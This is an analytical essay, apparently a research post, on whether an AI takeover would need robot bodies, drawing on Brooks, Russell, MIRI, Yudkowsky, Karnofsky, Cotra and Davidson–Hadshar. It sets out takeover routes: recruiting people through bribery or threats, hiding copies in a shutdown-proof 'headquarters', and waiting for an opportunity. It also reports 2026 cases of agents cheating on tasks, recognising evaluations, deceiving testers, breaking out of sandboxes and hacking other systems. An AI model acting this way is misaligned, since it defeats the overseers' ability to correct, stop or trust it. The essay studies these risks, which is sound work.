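Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. Brooks made a similar complaint about chess programs in his Edge essay of January 2015. MIRI used the same example to argue that Kasparov had no reason to worry about whether Deep Blue had intentions, since he lost either way. It wrote that Bostrom was imagining something like Deep Blue, but with expertise in physical objects in general instead of chess pieces.

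MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steered a robotic knight that could crush them. They would care about how well it played, not whether it met a philosopher's definition of a player. The scenario gives Deep Blue a robot, but the real Deep Blue relied on an IBM engineer who sat across from Kasparov and moved the pieces. Chess suits computers unusually well because a move is only information, and anybody can carry it out. MIRI acknowledged that a machine acting in the physical world would need different methods and would have to learn the rules of each new environment, but it did not discuss who or what would physically carry out the machine's moves.

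MIRI's other example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012, its algorithms, running faulty code, made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million before tax. The algorithms were not malicious, and MIRI described them as efficient at something their programmers had never intended them to do.

MIRI then named three assumptions behind Bostrom's argument: that buggy code can have real-world consequences, that it is possible to write a general version of Deep Blue, and that a mismatch between what the programmers intended and what they wrote would not necessarily cripple the machine.

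Knight Capital is good evidence for the first assumption. It also gives some support to the third, because the faulty code still worked well enough to trade at enormous speed. It is no evidence for the second, but Brooks disagreed with that assumption only about the date, since he thought human-level machines were possible in principle. The case is also weaker than Russell's, because the program did the wrong thing but did nothing to prevent the firm's staff from stopping it.

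### The condition nobody answered

Russell and MIRI were right that Brooks set the wrong test by asking whether a machine could be evil. A machine that competently pursues a badly chosen objective can do harm without any feelings about people. The title of Brooks's post relies on a contrast between tools and threats, but a tool can also be a threat, as Knight Capital's software was.

MIRI was a little unfair in treating Brooks's post as a failed reply to Bostrom, whom Brooks never mentioned in it. He was answering people in technology who had warned of malevolent AI, and Musk had spoken of summoning a demon only weeks earlier.

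The bigger gap concerns the second of the three conditions Brooks gave on Robohub, "dexterous hands and/or other tools". MIRI quoted several long passages from his post but not the sentence that lists the conditions. Russell came closest to answering when he wrote that a capable decision-maker could have an irreversible impact, especially if the internet connected it to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure". Perhaps such a connection could replace hands, but Russell mentioned it in only half a sentence and didn't argue the point.

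The omission is understandable if Brooks's argument was about intent, as most readers thought. But what roboticists knew best was how hard it is to get machines to handle physical objects, and someone who read the whole exchange would not have learned whether that difficulty mattered.

### Brooks's answer and Russell's rejoinder

Brooks does not seem to have replied to MIRI, but he did reply to Russell. In his essay on the seven deadly sins, Brooks (2017) quoted a proponent of the paperclip story, whose name he withheld "as an act of generosity". The passage comes word for word from Russell's January 2015 Edge essay. Russell had called the paperclip machine's decisions "just plain dumb", and Brooks applied the phrase to the idea that technology might evolve that way. As a motive, he suggested that researchers had found an intellectually interesting problem and had used their well-known voices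 to promote it as an urgent one.

The motive, real or not, has no bearing on whether the problem exists. Brooks's actual argument was that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing.

Russell answered Brooks by name in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that if the best plan for achieving the goals people set causes problems for them, the problems must involve things they valued but left out of the goals. The machine may be well aware of these problems, but they are "none of its concern". In the reservoir example, the program could have a perfect model of how fish die in a dry river and still sell the water.

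In a more everyday example, Russell said that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. This illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not determine goals. Russell thought that engineers who build systems to maximise a reward take the thesis for granted, because their algorithms accept any reward signal.

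Russell's argument shows what would follow if somebody built a powerful machine with a fixed and faulty objective, but not that anybody will build one. Brooks thought that no such program could arise in the real world, and Russell himself called the fixed objective "simply bad engineering". They still disagreed about whether the field was on course to build such machines anyway. Russell thought it was, and pointed to social media algorithms that maximised clicks by changing what people wanted.

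Today's language models don't fit either man's picture neatly. Developers train them on human writing and then reward them for responses that score well, without writing down a complete utility function. These models can usually explain what a person would object to, so Brooks was right to expect capable machines to understand people's wishes. They may not act on that understanding, but people can now test whether they do.

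### Acting against instructions in 2026

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. An agent is a program that carries out a long task with little supervision. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

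This kind of cheating is close to what Russell described, since the agent produces something that counts as success without doing what the person wanted. It requires no malice toward the person. But the two strongest models on the list cheated least, so greater ability does not always make the problem worse.

A low score may also mean that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

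OpenAI had a more serious failure in September 2026. The company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

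This episode partly supports both sides. The model worked well enough for OpenAI to plan its release, yet by the *Journal's* account it still strayed outside its tasks. Neither report attributes this to malice. But people noticed the problem, held the model back and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, much as Brooks had predicted for his "grumpy" machines. Anthropic's tests also show improvement. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

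Some AI failures have extended beyond tests without requiring a robot body. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

All this is strong evidence that a machine need not be malevolent to act against people's wishes. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, which would require a system to pursue an aim for a long time while people tried to stop it. A cheating rate measures how often an agent broke the rules, and is little evidence of how far it could have gone. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra by deciding not to release it, and the reports contain no evidence that the model could have prevented that.

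## Whether a takeover would need robot bodies

MIRI discussed physical means once in November 2014, in a single sentence about Jaron Lanier. Lanier had claimed in the Edge discussion that harm depends on the equipment that does it and hardly at all on the intelligence behind it. If he was right, a program without dangerous equipment would be harmless however intelligent it became.

### Lanier's drones

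In Lanier's example of cheap killer drones, it didn't matter much whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program sent them out. With enough drones, he said, even "an utterly random process" could be sending them.

He expected many harmful actuators to appear soon and concluded that society would need some new arrangement to stop people from misusing them. He thought people in technology found this so uncomfortable that they escaped into fantasies about AI. In his view, preventing AI from ever existing would do nothing about the real problem.

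MIRI replied to Lanier's claim in an aside in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. It compared the claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence, and listed this among the objections it could have made.

Chimpanzees have hands and are stronger than people, yet people decide what happens to chimpanzees. Because both species have hands, intelligence is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference, along with the language and culture that come with it. But the comparison doesn't show that intelligence can do without hands, and whales, which have very large brains but no hands, have never built anything.

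Lanier's example works because he chose an act that needs no judgement. A swarm that kills at random is terrible whoever launched it. But to govern a country with the same drones, whoever controls them has to decide whom to threaten and whom to spare, what to offer the army, and what to do when people start shooting the drones down. A random process can't do any of that, and the teenagers would probably do it badly. Because a takeover means lasting control, its outcome depends greatly on who or what controls the drones.

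This objection doesn't undermine his political conclusion. Rules about who can obtain deadly equipment would hinder a hostile program as well as a terrorist, and writing them doesn't require first settling what AI will be able to do.

### Catastrophe, seizing control and keeping it

The drones also show that whether an AI system would need robots depends on the outcome in question. It might cause a catastrophe, killing or harming a great many people, without gaining control of anything. It might seize control, so that it makes the important decisions and people can't overrule it. Or it might keep that control for decades, which requires somebody or something to generate its electricity and replace its worn-out parts.

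Causing a catastrophe takes less equipment than seizing or keeping control. In Randall Munroe's exception for nuclear weapons, computers lie to the people in the chain of command, who then turn the keys. This requires no robots, but it leaves nobody in charge. Seizing control takes force, or the obedience of people who have it, perhaps for only a few days, while keeping control takes a working economy.

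Roboticists' experience with fragile machines is most relevant to whether an AI could keep control. Robots that break down every few hours could not run a power grid for a year, but an AI might not need working robots to cause a single disaster.

### An AI with only an internet connection

The argument that an AI would not need a body predates the Edge discussion. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a very intelligent program that starts with internet access. It gets existing laboratories to make things for it and uses these to make better tools, until it has what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He compared the program, which tries another route if one is blocked, to a hacker who combines several minor weaknesses to gain full control of a computer.

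The final tool in this chain was molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that a program with this technology would not need to bother with "marching robot armies". He imagined the whole process taking about a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. He admitted that he had made up the scenario, and he thought a mind that fast would probably find a better plan.

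An engineer could object that thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction or a delivery, and that somebody still has to repeat a failed experiment. The story also still relies on actuators. It replaces clumsy robots with a far more speculative machine, nanotechnology of a kind nobody has built, and depends on superhuman intelligence to make it work. Yudkowsky regarded near-unlimited power as a cautious assumption for a designer, since an AI that would hurt people if it had magic already has something wrong with it. That is sensible advice about safety margins, but it is not evidence that an AI could get that power.

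Bostrom's 2014 book bases the case for takeover on a wider range of abilities. Chapter 6 calls them "cognitive superpowers", and they include hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and designing weapons and better AI. A program could use most of these over a network, although somebody would still have to build any weapons it designed. All of them are supposed to be far beyond human ability, which makes them hard to argue about, as Brooks complained in his example of Newton and the iPhone.

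Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to do without superhuman ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he assumed an AI that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He argued that numbers would make up for the lack of genius. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can then use the same computers to run a great many copies. He supposed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second:

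*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimated that this is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

Both figures are guesses. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy was about a tenth of the central estimate in the report he took it from. With the central estimate, the same computers could run 30 million copies, which is still larger than any army. So the argument holds even if the inputs are quite far off. It relies much more on the premise that all these copies would cooperate with each other against people, which he stated openly but put off defending until later essays.

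In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can only use the internet. He thought we should be worried, because they could recruit allies on Earth through bribery, threats or promises, make money on the markets, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. AI systems could do all this too, and they might not have to seize much equipment, because companies and armies would already have put them in charge of vehicles, drones and factories.

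The analogy leaves out that AI systems run on computers in buildings that people own, where the electricity can be cut off, as it could not be on another planet. Karnofsky addressed this problem in an appendix. He expected the AIs to look for a "headquarters", somewhere they could run safe from shutdown, perhaps on property rented by human allies. He also thought they would behave well most of the time and wait for a good opportunity, as people do before a revolution. If that is right, the gradual warnings that Brooks was counting on might not come. But a headquarters full of servers uses a lot of power and needs cooling, deliveries and repairs, and the resulting bills and visitors could reveal it.

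By 2025, Yudkowsky was placing less weight on exotic machinery. That year he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has an online supplement answering readers' questions. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they point out that an AI can pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help. Crime bosses have run their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might not need robots, since a couple of assistants in a laboratory could be enough.

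In some early cases, software has got people to go somewhere or take its side, sometimes without any plan to do so. Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because a language model had led them to expect one. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back. But going to see a parade is free and harms nobody. A crime boss who gives orders from prison also has an advantage over a chatbot, because he built his organisation before he went in, and its members know what happens to people who disobey him.

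### Software that hires people

AI agents have had an easier way to get physical work done since February 2026, when the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people. An agent searches for people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when somebody has done it.

The jobs are mostly small and often odd. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and another for playing exhibition badminton at $100 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to bring beer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also mentioned checking whether a shop's address exists and holding up a street sign for a photograph.

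The beer delivery is the most interesting of these examples. Semafor reports that the agent noticed the shortage, decided what to do about it and got a physical result without a robot. A roboticist could spend years building a machine that can find the beer, carry it through a crowd and put it down in the right place.

The market is much smaller than the publicity suggests. RentAHuman counted more than 776,000 sign-ups when JURIST wrote about it in July. On the platform's Y Combinator page, Liteplo reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to find work there.

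Plenty of people are willing to take orders from software, but few agents have money and something useful for people to do. An agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer who connected it, so a person can normally be held responsible, even if, as JURIST argued, the law is not ready for the arrangement. None of the reported tasks is sinister. People will probably refuse some jobs, but someone who does one small errand for a stranger often doesn't know what it is for.

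Software can also act through networked equipment. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got out of their test environments needed no hands because they hacked computers. Those break-ins support Karnofsky's assumption that capable AI systems will find security holes. But breaking into a computer is much easier than running the plant it belongs to, as Brooks's factory examples suggest.

More physical systems may soon accept such instructions. In *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* (2025), Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, expected a new generation of devices that interpret and carry out people's instructions, including robots and "anything from power grids to smart homes". A language model in a power grid's control room could use the grid as a very large actuator, without a robot body.

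### Who would keep the power on?

An AI that acts by hiring and persuading people still depends on them, and this engineering problem is the best objection to the argument that a takeover wouldn't need robot bodies. People replace worn-out chips, keep data centers from overheating, and generate the electricity that AI systems run on. A takeover that removed those people would leave the AI with no one to keep it running.

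Lanier had made a related point about translation software in his Edge essay. A translation program appears to work by itself, he wrote, but it needs new examples from millions of human translators every day because slang and current events keep changing. He worried that nobody paid these translators. The same observation applies to electricians, whose work is just as easy to overlook while the power is on.

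AI's demand for such workers is growing. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) put the American energy workforce at about 8.5 million in 2024. Most of them serve homes, cars and ordinary businesses, so an AI could do without many of them. But the figure leaves out everyone who makes chips, mines copper or drives lorries, and everyone outside the United States.

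Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, proposed a milestone based on this dependence. In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To survive, it would have to maintain its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Later it would need to find substitutes for whatever ran out.

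She chose this milestone because it bears on extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would be "taking themselves down with us". The same condition appears in the title of a forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*.

How quickly the machines would fail is debatable. Solar panels can work for years without maintenance, and a few computers attached to them might keep running for a long time. If those computers already controlled a workshop full of capable robots, they might be able to rebuild. But they would have to make or salvage chips before the old ones failed, and modern chipmaking depends on suppliers all over the world. An AI that cared about its own future would be taking an absurd risk by relying on this, and the people warning about AI takeover assume that a dangerous AI would plan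 well.

The objection is therefore strong against a sudden extinction carried out by software alone, but weaker against a takeover in which people survive. Cotra thought it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still relying on humans for important physical jobs. Human rulers routinely rely on the people they control for such work. Occupying armies have usually left local people to run the railways and waterworks, and most of those workers kept working because they needed the services too.

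Workers have some power over an AI that depends on them, since they can strike, sabotage equipment or leave. Their power depends on how many of them the AI needs and how easily it could replace them.

### How many people does an AI need?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has worked out the number properly, and she wanted somebody to go through the whole chain of production and count how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

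She thought it would be very important whether an AI needed a million people or a thousand. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep much of a society willing to cooperate. If it needs only a few hundred, a small group of willing defectors or frightened captives would be enough. So the danger could rise a lot before an AI needed no human workers at all.

Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people doing unskilled work while wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that something like this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, though he hoped people would not put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs machines can't do are scattered across the world, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. If an AI needed something from a mine in Chile, a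 person would have to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robot couldn't.

Lee also doubted that an AI would know enough. He suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answered that companies would have a good commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, as a new employee does.

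Both answers are reasonable, but the second may be slow and expensive in a chip factory, where mistakes ruin costly material. Under the first, people would create much of the AI's independence themselves by automating one profitable job after another, and the AI would need no hostile plan at that stage.

Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Research on expert forecasts gives little reason to trust either estimate, though Lee did have a relevant forecast of his own to learn from. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour, already seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere.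 The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Later in the year, in another post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described stages in machines becoming independent of people. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as has happened in chess. Farming has tractors and combine harvesters but has not reached adequacy, because without farm workers the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

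Cotra expected AI research to pass through these stages before the production of chips and power did. She wrote that by the time AI systems had reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on an automated military, and taking over would be "trivial" for the AI systems. That is probably true, but it is close to saying that AI could take over once people had given it control of everything. It is harder to judge whether AI systems could take over at adequacy or just before it, when they could manage without people only with great difficulty and terrible damage to themselves.

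### How fast a robot workforce could grow

If keeping control without people requires robots, it matters how many robots there are and how fast they could build more. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated that speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough note. They write that many routes to takeover involve AI systems gaining control of new infrastructure, so faster growth in robots would allow a takeover sooner.

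Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to begin with human workers. An AI could watch people through the cameras and microphones on their phones and advise each of them as they work. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and their organisations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as people lost office jobs. The product of these estimates, rounded, is a tenfold increase in physical output without any better robots. This is probably too high, because organisations are productive partly because their workers are, so the calculation counts that benefit twice. But even a threefold increase would be enormous, and AI systems would be supervising the work in a great many workplaces.

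Fully automated factories would come next. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways how long such factories would take to double the number of robots, assuming that AI could already control a robot as well as a person controls their body.

The method they trust more starts with American manufacturing, where factories each year add value equal to roughly half of what their buildings and equipment are worth. Putting all of that value into more buildings and equipment would double the total in about two years. Working day and night under very capable management would speed this up, and they settled on a doubling time of a year or less.

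Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times the hours, and they suppose it is also twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But those robots would soon need new factories, which take a year or two to build, and this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management would lower it to about one year.

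Davidson and Hadshar are not quite consistent about the first doubling time. They suggest about a year in their main text but conclude with "a few years" in their appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, and Lee thought replacing human labour would take at least 100 million robots. Growing from 100,000 to 100 million would take ten doublings.

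| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| One year, then faster as costs fall | About 5½ years |
| One year | 10 years |
| Two years | 20 years |
| Six years | 60 years |

The top row uses Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole, in which production has to double three times before costs halve and growth becomes twice as fast. In every row but the last, the years are counted from when robots can do essentially every physical job, which they can't yet do. So most of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee could come from when the count starts and whether each doubling takes one year or several.

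Davidson and Hadshar also asked how fast the growth could eventually become. They calculated that sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoids, more than 10,000 for every person alive, and extrapolated the fall in costs to that number. Their middle estimate was a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive was less than a second, which shows that such a long extrapolation is worth little. They preferred a limit of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed the case for doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources might set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

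Lee's main objection is that robots need repair too often. He described a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs fixing after a few days, but a human body, with the right inputs, works for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will find it worth using.

A robot that takes five months to pay for itself has to last longer than five months, or the robot workforce will shrink. Repairs can extend a robot's life, but they take labour that could have gone into building more robots. Fragile machines may therefore be unable to multiply without human help, however clever the software that controls them. Davidson and Hadshar used a price for robots but no breakdown rate, and the field records that Carlson and Murphy collected suggest they should have included one.

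### Better brains for existing robots

Cotra and Lee agreed that today's humanoids are not very useful, but disagreed about whether the main problem was their intelligence or their bodies. Cotra thought the lack of intelligence was the bigger obstacle, as it had been for self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the same view in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, and they add that the longer AI takes to become very intelligent, the more robots will already exist when it does.

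If robots are clumsy mainly because they lack intelligence, a large number of them could become capable workers almost at once, because a company needs only an afternoon to copy new software to every robot it has sold. If the main problem is their hands and joints, the company would have to manufacture new hands one at a time. People would then have years to see the change coming, and they could limit how many robots anyone builds.

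Some recent work supports Cotra. Rus reported in January 2025 that a company associated with the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel was developing chatbots that control robot arms on request, and had raised more than $222 million for sorting robots in warehouses. She also described a robot at Carnegie Mellon that jumped onto obstacles twice its own height and across gaps twice its length, using one camera, imprecise motors and a single neural network. Engineers had long assumed that this sort of agility required precise hardware. Cotra mentioned a similar advance at Google DeepMind, which had released videos of general-purpose robots that coped when somebody slightly disturbed their surroundings. Videos like these are weak evidence on their own, since they don't show how often the robot failed before it succeeded.

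A robot's ability to jump also doesn't show how well it can use its hands. Lee pointed out that dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for robots because they are mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and the human hand has many touch sensors to judge that force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised Brooks's more recent argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so no AI can learn it from data. Others reply that a robot might use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

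Lee himself thought that if cheap, reliable humanoids became common, they could do most jobs even with "crappy hands", perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He said that a rapid rise in the number of such robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would reconsider if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, and she wanted to see both the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids factories produce graphed over time.

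## Whether an unreliable machine can still be dangerous

Robots whose elbows wear out every week would ruin a delivery company, but the wear would matter much less to an army that expected to lose each robot on its first day. A robot worker has to succeed nearly every time because somebody has to deal with each failure, while a weapon needs to succeed only sometimes if its owner has plenty of them. Munroe and others who joked about the robot apocalypse judged hostile robots by the standard for workers.

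### Thirty steps and fifty machines

Suppose a household robot clears a table in 30 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If any mistake spoils the job, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, its chance of finishing is:

*0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55*

So a robot that makes a mistake on one step in 50 fails at nearly half its jobs. To finish 95% of them, it would have to cut its mistakes to about one step in 600. At the original error rate, it would finish 74% of its jobs if it noticed and corrected half its mistakes.

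Now suppose someone sends fifty machines at one target, and each has a 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995*

On average, 45 of the fifty fail, but the attack almost always succeeds because one hit is enough. If destroying the target takes five hits, the chance of success falls to 57%, and if it takes ten, to less than 3%.

Over a longer period, what matters is availability, the share of time a machine is fit to work:

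*Availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean repair time)*

A robot that runs for 24 hours between failures and takes 20 hours to repair works about 55% of the time (24 ÷ 44), close to the availability Carlson, Murphy and Nelson measured in field robots in 2004. An owner who needs 100 of these robots working at any moment has to buy about 183. A repair crew that took only two hours would raise availability to 92%, although the robots would break down just as often. Without a repair crew, a robot stops working for good the first time it fails.

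The calculation for the fifty machines assumes that they fail independently, but machines of the same model often fail together because they run the same software, use the same radio frequencies and fly through the same weather. Suppose the enemy jams the radio on 30% of days, which stops all fifty, and on the other days each machine gets through about 14% of the time. Each still succeeds 10% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 99.5% to 70%. If all fifty always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 10%, the same as for a single machine.

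Correlated failures therefore help defenders, who can look for a weakness that the whole fleet shares. They are bad for everybody else when the machines do useful work, such as driving people around a city.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote employee to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

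In a filing to California's utilities regulator the next month, Waymo (2026) said that lights had started going out by noon and that its cars had coped well for the first few hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 PM, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold up a car for two minutes.

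The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

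Remote help works well as long as cars need it at different times. If each of the 829 cars needed help 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, about eight would be waiting at any moment, and almost never more than twenty, so a small team could manage. But a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once, and those left waiting slow traffic for the others. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so nobody outside the company can check how thin its staffing was.

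Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, treated the episode as evidence of how many people a driverless car needs. Besides the remote staff, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger has left open, and people at the depots clean the cars and plug them in. Brooks wondered what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the workers would have their own safety to think about. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he described another traffic jam lasting several hours, which Waymo's cars caused on July 4 as crowds gathered to watch fireworks.

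Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. This should help with the next power cut, but it will help less with a shared problem that nobody has thought of yet.

Nobody gained any power from the stalled taxis, so the episode is not a small-scale takeover. But jokes about robots getting stuck assume that a stuck robot is harmless, and these taxis may have harmed the patient in the ambulance.

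### Flying drones in Ukraine

The strongest evidence that fragile machines can do great harm comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies use huge numbers of cheap drones. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A former operator who kept statistics reported in War on the Rocks that 43% of sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20% and 30% when it included missions the crew had to refuse because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference.

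Long-range drones fail more often, at a rate no factory would accept in a robot. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a finding by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, that about 10% reach their targets when Russia's air defences are saturated or broken through.

These drones have nevertheless changed the war. According to *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, about 1.4 million Russian soldiers were killed, wounded or missing between February 2022 and June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead. Ukraine had 525,000 to 625,000 casualties, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. The study cites estimates that drones cause more than 90% of Russian casualties. That share probably describes recent fighting better than the early years, when artillery caused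 more of the casualties. If it holds for 2026, when Russia has had at least 30,000 casualties a month, drones are killing or wounding about 27,000 Russian soldiers a month.

CSIS also estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian casualty in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war. It attributes the change largely to Ukraine's drones. These figures may be inaccurate, since wartime casualty counts are always uncertain and CSIS argues for more military aid to Ukraine. But even if drones caused half as many casualties as these estimates imply, they would still be among the deadliest weapons in use.

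The long-range strikes have had more mixed results. They have reduced Russia's capacity to refine oil and caused petrol shortages in some areas, but CSIS judges that they "have not crippled Russia's war machine". A single drone can set fire to a fuel tank, but stopping a large country from fighting takes many hits, so a 10% success rate becomes a serious handicap.

A flying drone also avoids most of what roboticists find difficult. It doesn't have to walk, open a door or pick anything up, and its pilot does much of the seeing and deciding. Brooks's experience with robot hands and Pratt's with robots falling over therefore help little in judging how dangerous a drone is.

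### Robots on the ground

Ground robots are closer to the machines that roboticists were joking about, because they have to cross mud, craters and rubble. Ukraine's are mostly small vehicles on wheels or tracks. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported that they completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. Units earn points for each successful mission, so the total doesn't show how many missions failed.

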